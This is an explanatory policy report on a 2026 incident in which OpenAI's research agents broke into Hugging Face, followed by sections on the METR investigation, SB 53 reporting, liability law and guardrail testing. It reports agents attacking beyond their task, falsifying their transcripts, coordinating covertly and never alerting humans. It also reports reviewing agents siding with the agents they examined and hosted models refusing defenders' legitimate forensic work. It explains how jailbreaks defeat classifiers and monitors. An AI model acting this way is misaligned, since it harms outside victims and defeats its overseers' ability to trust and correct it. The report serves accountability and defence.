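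The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR's agreement with OpenAI on 29 July was narrower. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models were involved and what the agents did, thought and concealed. OpenAI suggested the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

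Several subjects were out of scope:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs worked

OpenAI told METR that it chose the starting date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day. The end date marked the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates are reasonable for a study of one attack, but they exclude the events of May and the attack on OpenAI's own servers on 19 July.

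Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research did the work. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had restricted access to.

The extra visits improved the evidence. On the first visit, the assessors worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. A later check showed that these contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the assessors could verify, which raised the coverage to more than 90 percent. The assessors learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which their report would have missed if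 they had stopped after two days as planned.

They found that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the highly persistent research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. In three to six cases, an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

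The assessors could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One did not make clear that an attacker had lied by labelling a malicious code change as diagnostics. METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The basic counts are probably sound, because the assessors checked parts of the work against known data, but the descriptions of the agents' motives are less certain.

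### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The assessors' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. It also removed some details of how it had trained the main model. METR had secured the right to describe the terms of its work, and it stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

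The assessors also faced less formal pressure, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR said this concern had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but that it stood by its conclusions. Readers can take the findings seriously and still suspect that the pressure softened the report's tone.

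On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit" and that the agents' activity was wider than the company had acknowledged (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). The first charge is correct in that OpenAI controlled the audit's period, access and redactions. But METR had already disclosed all of this, and OpenAI twice invited the assessors back to address the gaps they had found. OpenAI declined to assemble a complete dataset in early August because of the time it would take, but provided most of what the assessors wanted later that month.

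Blumenthal also wrote that the agents had worked together to avoid detection. METR's evidence is more limited, because the agents' stated target was the automated scorer and there were only a few weaker signs that they tried to deceive people.

The charge of wider activity has better support. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, in May. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison, who collected these reports, dates the first test edits on one wiki to 11 May. OpenAI's technical report dates the first note on its package server to 12 May.

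On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its review "to date" had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may still be true, since the agents did not take over Wikimedia's systems. But OpenAI's later description of the intrusion as an outlier now looks less convincing. OpenAI researchers had told METR that the models had a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards. METR recorded this in a footnote because wider patterns were outside its scope.

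OpenAI's public response to later incidents has focused mainly on prevention. In October, its chief strategy officer said the company had added monitoring after a breach involving Medicare so that staff could intervene immediately if models in training reached the internet without permission.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to offer a neutral party the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates air crashes. If it didn't, the reader suggested a law requiring companies to submit to investigation after severe enough incidents. Such investigators could follow the evidence back to May without asking OpenAI to widen the scope. But they would need experts in model training, many of whom work for the companies or have close ties to them.

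### Assessors with standing access

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees lasting access to its internal tools, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

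OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A delay could be justified while a flaw remains unpatched, but after an incident it could also keep criticism out of the news until public interest has faded. Assessors should at least be free to disclose that they agreed to a delay.

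Two METR reports of 5 November show how redaction can work. Both concern how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, not an intrusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

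METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, though they know roughly how much is missing.

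Before the October announcement, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors can draw on a regulator's legal powers.

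These objections matter most when a company has decided to hide something. OpenAI's problem in July was that teams each knew part of what had happened and nobody combined what they knew. An assessor who could read internal incident reports might have asked on 27 June why agents were using a package server to exchange messages. But METR's six people at Anthropic could easily miss such a report among thousands, and neither company has promised to stop a test if an assessor objects.

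## What regulators do with reports, and who is liable

A government agency can do more with an incident report than a company's invited assessors can, if the law lets it demand records, warn others or impose penalties. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under SB 53, has few of these powers. The state's attorney general has more and has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. But American computer-crime law depends on intent, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

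### How California's office handles a report

Cal OES must review every report from a developer, but the law does not say how quickly or in what order. A sensible order would start with incidents where someone can still prevent harm, because an intruder is still active, a flaw has no patch or a victim does not know about the incident. By that test, Anthropic's three test incidents would have been more urgent in late July than the much larger Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face already knew what had happened, but none of the victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

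The office would next ask for more detail, since the developer has to supply only a few basic facts. SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives the office no express power to question a developer or demand its logs, so the developer can ignore a follow-up question unless the attorney general takes up the matter.

Confidentiality rules are stricter. Before passing a report on, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This is reasonable because a report describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The office must also restrict developers' summaries of risk from internal use of their models to staff who need to see them. The clause that lets it send incident reports to other agencies does not mention these summaries, so it is doubtful that the office could share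 them with the federal government. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the summaries are among the most likely sources of information about national security, which the federal government is better placed to handle.

The list of recipients also leaves out private companies. If a report showed that other organisations were exposed, the office would probably have to pass it to a federal agency such as CISA and hope that it warned them. This could matter when several developers share a supplier, as Anthropic and Meta did with Irregular, because an agency that learned of one incident could tell the supplier's other customers to check their tests.

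The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It must combine and anonymise the incidents the office has reviewed, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The report might not include the Hugging Face intrusion, which the office considers outside the law's scope. There are also so few frontier developers that readers could easily guess which company had a particular incident, so the office may publish little more than totals.

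It is unclear how many people the office can spare for this work. The governor's budget gives Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions for 2026–27, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). That covers the whole agency, including earthquake safety and emergency communications, and most of the money is for grants and special programmes. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, has since joined the office. California recently enacted two laws on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These laws may eventually give the state more outside experts to call on.

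### What a report could have achieved in June

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the reporting system is meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". SB 53 provides for tracking these events but does little to ensure that they are addressed promptly.

If OpenAI had reported on 27 June that agents were probing its research network and leaving one another messages, Cal OES could have read the report, sent it to another agency, and asked questions that OpenAI was free to ignore. Cal OES could not have inspected the package server or ordered OpenAI to stop the test. Unless OpenAI or another agency had acted on the report, the July intrusion would probably still have happened.

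The report would still have had some value. OpenAI's managers might have learned about the message board while preparing it, and the attorney general would have had a dated record of what the company knew. But most of the benefit depends on someone being able to act on the report. Arnold and Llerena argue that a state agency with limited authority could impose the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. They want agencies to have investigative powers, enough expert staff to understand what companies tell them, and authority to warn vulnerable companies.

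### Accident inquiries and enforcement cases

An investigation can aim to find out what went wrong or to establish whether someone broke the law. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual American model for the first approach. It can subpoena records and witnesses but cannot fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers lend it engineers, but claimants' lawyers cannot take part in its investigations. Federal law keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although claimants can use its investigators' factual findings.

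The Department of Homeland Security tried a weaker version for computer intrusions. Its Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, had members from government and industry. It could not compel evidence, so it depended on companies to provide it. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese group's theft of government emails. The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct its public account of the cause, which had been out of date for months. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

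| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | State attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can compel evidence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can seek penalties | No | No | Yes |
| Usual public result | Report and recommendations | Report and recommendations | Lawsuit, settlement or no announcement |
| Main reason for a company to cooperate | Subpoenas, and limits on using the board's report in court | Reputation and goodwill | Fear of penalties |

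California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is pursuing the enforcement approach. He can ask the questions that METR and Redwood Research agreed to leave out, including whether OpenAI responded properly to what it knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that METR and Redwood's report hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". But a researcher who spoke openly to METR may say much less to someone who could sue the company. The legal basis for a penalty is also uncertain. If the intrusion was not reportable, OpenAI cannot have broken SB 53 by not reporting it, though Bonta could examine whether the company followed its published safety framework or broke other laws.

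The accident model looks better for learning from incidents, provided investigators can compel evidence. It can work alongside enforcement, as it does after an air crash, when the Federal Aviation Administration can gather its own evidence and impose penalties while the NTSB looks for the cause. Both kinds of investigator need intact records. A House proposal, the AI Kill Switch bill, would require companies to preserve model weights and activity data after certain incidents, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

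### Who intended the intrusion?

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. In a misuse incident, the hackers have that intent and the model is their tool. How the law applies to them is clear enough, though prosecutors may never catch them.

An autonomous incident is harder. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. The result, Ohm said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", as Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reported. The difficulty is that the law needs a person or a company to charge, and each candidate has a good defence:

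- **The agents.** METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task. This would be damaging evidence against a person, but a program cannot be a defendant.
- **The researchers who ran the test.** They intended the agents to break into practice targets, which OpenAI had authorised. They did not intend an attack on Hugging Face.
- **The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June.** They knew that agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network. The attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away.
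- **The people who restarted testing on 7 July.** They believed that engineers had fixed the server. Even if that belief was careless, it was not an intention to enter somebody else's computers.
- **OpenAI as a company.** A company can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, and some courts have let juries add together what different employees knew. But courts have been reluctant to construct an intention that no individual employee had.

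Prosecutors who cannot prove that a defendant knew a fact can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead. This requires that the defendant believed the fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that wilful blindness could apply to a company that deploys powerful agents and avoids asking how they get their results. It fits OpenAI less well, because the staff who responded in June and July did investigate, although they drew the wrong conclusions.

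Prosecutors could also try the CFAA's recklessness clause. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that disabling safeguards during a hacking test that had some connection to the internet could support a charge. But the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must be intentional. Prosecutors would also have to prove damage, which means impairing data or systems, and most of what the agents did at Hugging Face was reading and copying.

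The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve this problem. In 1991 a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and done more harm than he expected. But Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system, but Porsche had at least chosen to send the update to its customers' cars.

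Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. The department's policy requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A June 2026 executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI for illegal hacking, but did not change the offence.

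Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the defence gets weaker with each incident, because only the first company could say it did not know its models might do this. Kajunju has a point, but a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular test will lead to a break-in. That general awareness would usually show recklessness rather than knowledge. This would change if the company kept running a test after seeing its agents inside a stranger's network.

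A civil case supports that distinction. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser kept entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. Alston & Bird reports that a court granted a preliminary injunction without asking whether a person had directed each visit, although the order is on hold during an appeal. Perplexity had received an explicit warning, whereas Hugging Face could not have warned OpenAI because it did not know whose agents were attacking it.

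### Claims by victims

The CFAA also lets victims sue, but they must prove a violation, so they face the same problem with intent. A negligence claim does not require intent, but the victim would have to show that the developer owed the victim reasonable care, failed to take that care, and that this failure caused a loss that the law compensates.

Hugging Face would have plenty of evidence that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off and continued after several warnings, and it has conceded that it should have responded earlier. It could reply that nobody had foreseen this behaviour, but that is less convincing after May, when agents had already reached the internet and used strangers' accounts. In California, OpenAI could not escape a claim merely by arguing that the agents acted on their own, since the state recently barred that defence in civil cases, according to Alston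 & Bird.

A company suing a developer may find it harder to prove a loss that courts will compensate than to prove carelessness. American courts often refuse compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss, without injury or property damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and investigate, and a court might treat much of the cost as purely financial loss. A company could try to show that the agents had damaged its machines or data, or rely on a contract if it had one with the developer. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, for instance because it responded too slowly to its alerts over a weekend. In California, shared fault would reduce any award but not necessarily defeat the claim.

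Customers have an even weaker case if the agents copied their data and nothing further happened to it. A hospital would have a much stronger case if its patients were hurt when an agent disabled its equipment.

Ohm argued that ordinary civil law was flexible enough to deal with AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Ohm also proposed strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. The proposal would cover serious injuries and deaths, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. For other losses, Ohm suggested a new right to sue when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack.

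The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair business practices without proving that the company meant to cause harm. But it would have to show substantial injury to consumers, which is difficult when the main victim is another technology company.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. The main terms, according to the Taiwanese news story by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, are:

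| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that causes damage or loss by hacking | Fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| State of mind | A combination of knowledge and recklessness | Knew or should have known that the agent was able to hack |
| Liability | Criminal and civil | Criminal and civil |
| Who can prosecute | US attorney general and state attorneys general | US attorney general and state attorneys general |

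Hawley said the law's existing criminal penalties for hacking would apply. For a first offence, these range from a year in prison for simple unauthorised access to ten years for some intentional damage. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. As a developer, it would struggle to deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, since it was measuring that ability. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a prosecutor would have a fair chance of proving that they were not. The outcome under the operator rule is less certain. Hawley described the rule as covering "reckless deployment", but if prosecutors must prove that the operator knew the agent would cause harm, much of the old problem remains.

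The developer rule has the opposite weakness. Nearly every advanced model can hack to some degree, so almost every frontier developer would meet its knowledge test. Criminal liability would then depend on whether a developer had "reasonable safeguards", and engineers do not yet agree on what those are. Federal law sometimes punishes carelessness as a crime, as with negligent water pollution, but usually with lighter sentences than for deliberate acts. A safer version would reserve prison for recklessness and leave carelessness to civil courts.

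The rule could also apply to misuse. If a customer directed an agent to attack a hospital, the agent's developer could also be prosecuted for weak guardrails. This would give companies a strong reason to improve their guardrails. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the guardrails on copies that people have already downloaded, so it might face liability for years or stop releasing such models.

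At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, worried more about falling behind China. Hawley compared agents to other products, whose makers are responsible if they build them recklessly and people get hurt. The comparison is persuasive when developers skip known precautions, and competition with China is not a good reason to let them do so. Bailey's objection was more technical: he told Johnson that computer-crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and doubted whether amending this one would help.

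Other members of Congress prefer to make civil claims easier. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would do this for third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Whether liability discourages reporting

Publishing an account like OpenAI's is risky, as Ohm's remark about a confession also illustrates, because a company that describes its mistakes in detail gives prosecutors and claimants much of their case. After ordinary data breaches, lawyers often discourage investigators from writing a full report, because a court might order the company to hand it over. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a consultant's report on its breach to the people suing it.

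The evidence from 2026 on whether fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure is mixed. OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, but only a day after linking its own agents to it. It later published a detailed report, despite obvious legal risks. Google said nothing publicly about its three incidents for at least seven weeks. Nobody outside the companies knows how much fear of lawsuits influenced either decision. OpenAI had less choice than Google, because the intrusion was already public and Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

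Liability can also lead companies to keep better records. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce guardrails, including who approved it and which containment measures they relied on, because a written risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The same documents would help investigators. Candour is probably most at risk when a company is deciding whether to report an incident at all, especially if the victim has noticed nothing.

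The law can reduce that danger without protecting the conduct itself. CIRCIA, for example, bars the use of a company's report as evidence in enforcement. Aviation rules go further for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system, though not after an accident or a crime. SB 53's reporting section has no bar like CIRCIA's. California could add one without weakening victims' claims, because victims would still have access to the logs and witnesses.

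### Protection for employees

Employees may be regulators' only source of information when a company decides not to report an incident. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish annual summaries of employees' reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

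Cal OES is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. An employee who uses its public portal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of the law.

Neither protection would have helped an engineer much if they had wanted to warn outsiders on 27 June. The agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face, there was no obvious violation to report, and the engineer would have found it difficult to link messages on a package server to a catastrophe. SB 53 could protect more useful warnings if it covered any reasonable belief that a model was escaping its developer's control. It also protects only employees, so outside assessors such as METR's staff at Anthropic depend mainly on their access agreements for protection.

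## Testing guardrails and deciding how widely to release a model

The Hawley and Murphy bill would base a developer's liability on whether it had reasonable safeguards against hacking. Without an agreed standard, each developer tests its own guardrails and decides who may use its models. After an incident, the developer has to test whether the guardrails would stop a repeat and reconsider whether the model should stay available on the same terms.

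OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of current guardrails. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI published this one alongside Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after admitting its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The layers and their limits

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work without any other software. They stop people who ask directly for help breaking into a company. They are weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the training. The model also has little information about who is asking, and a hired security tester and a criminal may type the same request. Users can retrain their copy of an open-weight model until it no longer refuses.

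Classifiers can catch harmful answers from a jailbroken model. OpenAI runs them in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or dangerous biology, then a slower model examines the responses and blocks the riskiest. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which read the model's internal signals as it writes. If the signals suggest a harmful answer, the system holds back the text until it has gone through another check. Classifiers have trouble detecting an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, and they can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers.

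Account monitoring covers many conversations, so it can detect a user who keeps trying after repeated refusals. OpenAI can then apply stricter refusals to the account, limit what it can do or ban it. But the user may already have obtained something useful by then, and a banned attacker can open another account or steal one. When a business builds a product on OpenAI's model, OpenAI can act against a single end user if the business chooses to label each user's traffic.

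Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get and give investigators a name to start from, but they don't show what a user intends to do. Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* describes "know your customer" checks, a term borrowed from banking, as one of three pillars of OpenAI's approach to cyber risk.

Trusted access uses such checks to relax the other layers for vetted security workers. OpenAI introduced its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now also calls it Daybreak. Approved users can get a setting called Daybreak Blue, in which the model refuses fewer security requests. Monitoring continues, and the most dangerous requests stay blocked. A dishonest employee at an approved company could still misuse this access, as could someone using a stolen account. To guard against account theft, OpenAI requires individual members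 to switch on stronger account security.

These layers mainly guard against misuse. To prevent autonomous incidents, OpenAI added a monitor to Astra that checks an agent's chain of thought and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs while the agent is acting, so some harm may occur before it does so. On some connections used by software developers, it also cannot link separate requests into one history or stop the agent automatically.

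### Three measures

A guardrail test should report both the share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocks and the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. Either figure alone can mislead, because a system can score perfectly on the first by blocking everything or on the second by blocking nothing.

Testers should also report the effort needed to defeat the guardrail, measured in attempts, hours of skilled work or computing power. The most important case is a universal jailbreak, which works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Someone who finds one can keep using it and share it with others.

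The number of attempts matters because attackers can try again. If a guardrail blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is about 51 percent (1 − 0.95^14). On the same assumptions, an operation that needs ten prohibited answers in a row has about a one in ten trillion chance of success (0.05^10). A universal jailbreak breaks the assumption of independence, because a method that worked once will probably work on the next request too. Closing accounts after a few blocked attempts helps by limiting how often an attacker can try.

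A jailbreak may also degrade the model so much that its answers are useless. OpenAI's testers therefore check how many prohibited tasks a jailbreak unlocks and then how much skill the model keeps. For hacking, they use ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company is working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make results from different developers easier to compare.

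### Results from 2026

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with the other safeguards switched off. The test used a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cyber prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July intrusion, refused 59 percent. The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because the prompts were designed to defeat its predecessors.

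| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Average safety score on cyber chats drawn from real use (maximum 1) | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Average safety score on realistic agent tasks (maximum 1) | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Harmful biology requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| Exploit demonstrations completed, standard access | 5% | 2.4% |
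| Exploit demonstrations completed, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |

Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the chats drawn from real use, though both scored high.

The biology figures come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested both models with safeguards on. They are useful here because they cover both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. Because harmless requests are much more common in ordinary use, this trade-off is less favorable than it looks from the percentages.

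The exploit demonstrations show more clearly how the standard guardrails hinder defenders. Security teams write small working attacks to prove that a flaw is real and decide what to fix first. Astra completed 92 percent of these tasks with Daybreak Blue and 2.4 percent without it, so the standard guardrails, rather than a lack of skill, must account for nearly all the failures without it. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced requests that went beyond the scheme's intended scope.

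OpenAI also attacked the whole system with its guardrails working together. Known jailbreaks and variations on them did not produce a successful exploit on ExploitBench. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of this testing used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The testers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot do, so the same search would probably take an outsider more computing.

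Four private companies also tested the guardrails. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. This result is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours each company spent, and it may soon be outdated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). Developers may have blocked that technique since, but a new one could appear at any time.

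### A worked example

Suppose an AI company handles 1,000,000 sessions about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest.

- Attacks stopped: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- Legitimate sessions blocked: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of blocks that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = about 9 percent

More than nine in ten of the blocked sessions are legitimate, even though the classifier rarely misclassifies either legitimate or malicious sessions. Legitimate sessions outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more blocks than all the attacks do.

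A classifier gives each session a risk score, and the company chooses the score at which to block. The next table adds a more lenient threshold and a stricter one, with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Legitimate sessions blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Original (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
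| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the original one interrupts about 60 more legitimate sessions for each extra attack stopped. Moving from the original threshold to the strict one interrupts 999 more for each extra attack stopped. The strict threshold therefore makes sense only if missing an attack is worse than interrupting about 1,000 legitimate sessions. That may well be true of an attack that could shut down a hospital, but probably not of one that defaces a website, so companies should set different thresholds for different kinds of request.

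They can also set different thresholds for different users. If one in ten sessions from previously flagged accounts is malicious, 91 percent of the original classifier's blocks in that group are correct. Among vetted defenders, where perhaps one session in 100,000 is malicious, only about one block in 1,000 is correct. This difference supports OpenAI's decision to apply stricter refusals to risky accounts and relax them under Daybreak.

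A second check also helps. Suppose a slower reviewer examines everything the original classifier flags, confirms 95 percent of the real attacks and releases 90 percent of the legitimate sessions. The company then stops about 900 attacks and blocks 999 legitimate sessions. Compared with the lenient threshold, it stops about 100 more attacks without interrupting more legitimate work. The second check requires more computing and delays the users under review.

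The example treats every wrongful block as equally harmful. Losing a session is a nuisance for a student doing coursework, but a company may lose help in the middle of an attack.

### When guardrails block the defender

This happened to Hugging Face in July (section 1). Fortune (2026), citing the company's post-mortem, reported that the models that "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face replaced them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

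Hugging Face used agents running on GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It estimated that this took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. Some defenders might prefer a local model for that reason, even if hosted models never refused their requests.

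The refusals were the most harmful kind of wrongful block. Meanwhile, the intruder faced no such refusals, because OpenAI had switched off the classifiers for its test. Hugging Face called this an asymmetry but said it was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. That seems right, because real attackers would also like help with failed commands and could present them as logs from an attack on themselves.

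Trusted access is the obvious remedy, but it has to be in place before an incident. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme only once the two companies were working together, after the forensic work had begun. Membership would not have given Hugging Face access to Anthropic's models. A company that relies on several developers has to apply to each one, or hope for approval within hours during an emergency.

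Developers could also have their classifiers judge the model's answer rather than the pasted input. A summary of a log is much less useful to a criminal than a new exploit, so this could allow some work that judging the input would block. To test this, a developer could give its models real logs from past attacks and publish the share of analysis requests they refuse.

Hugging Face recommends preparing for incidents by choosing and checking a capable model that runs locally. This requires suitable hardware and staff, which small firms may lack (see section 10).

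### Would OpenAI's production guardrails have stopped the intrusion?

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says the guardrails on its products "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. Six days later, the company's *Path to Astra* made the stronger claim that they "would have prevented" it. The claim about detection is easier to support, because detecting an incident doesn't always stop it. On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's network, and staff let the test continue.

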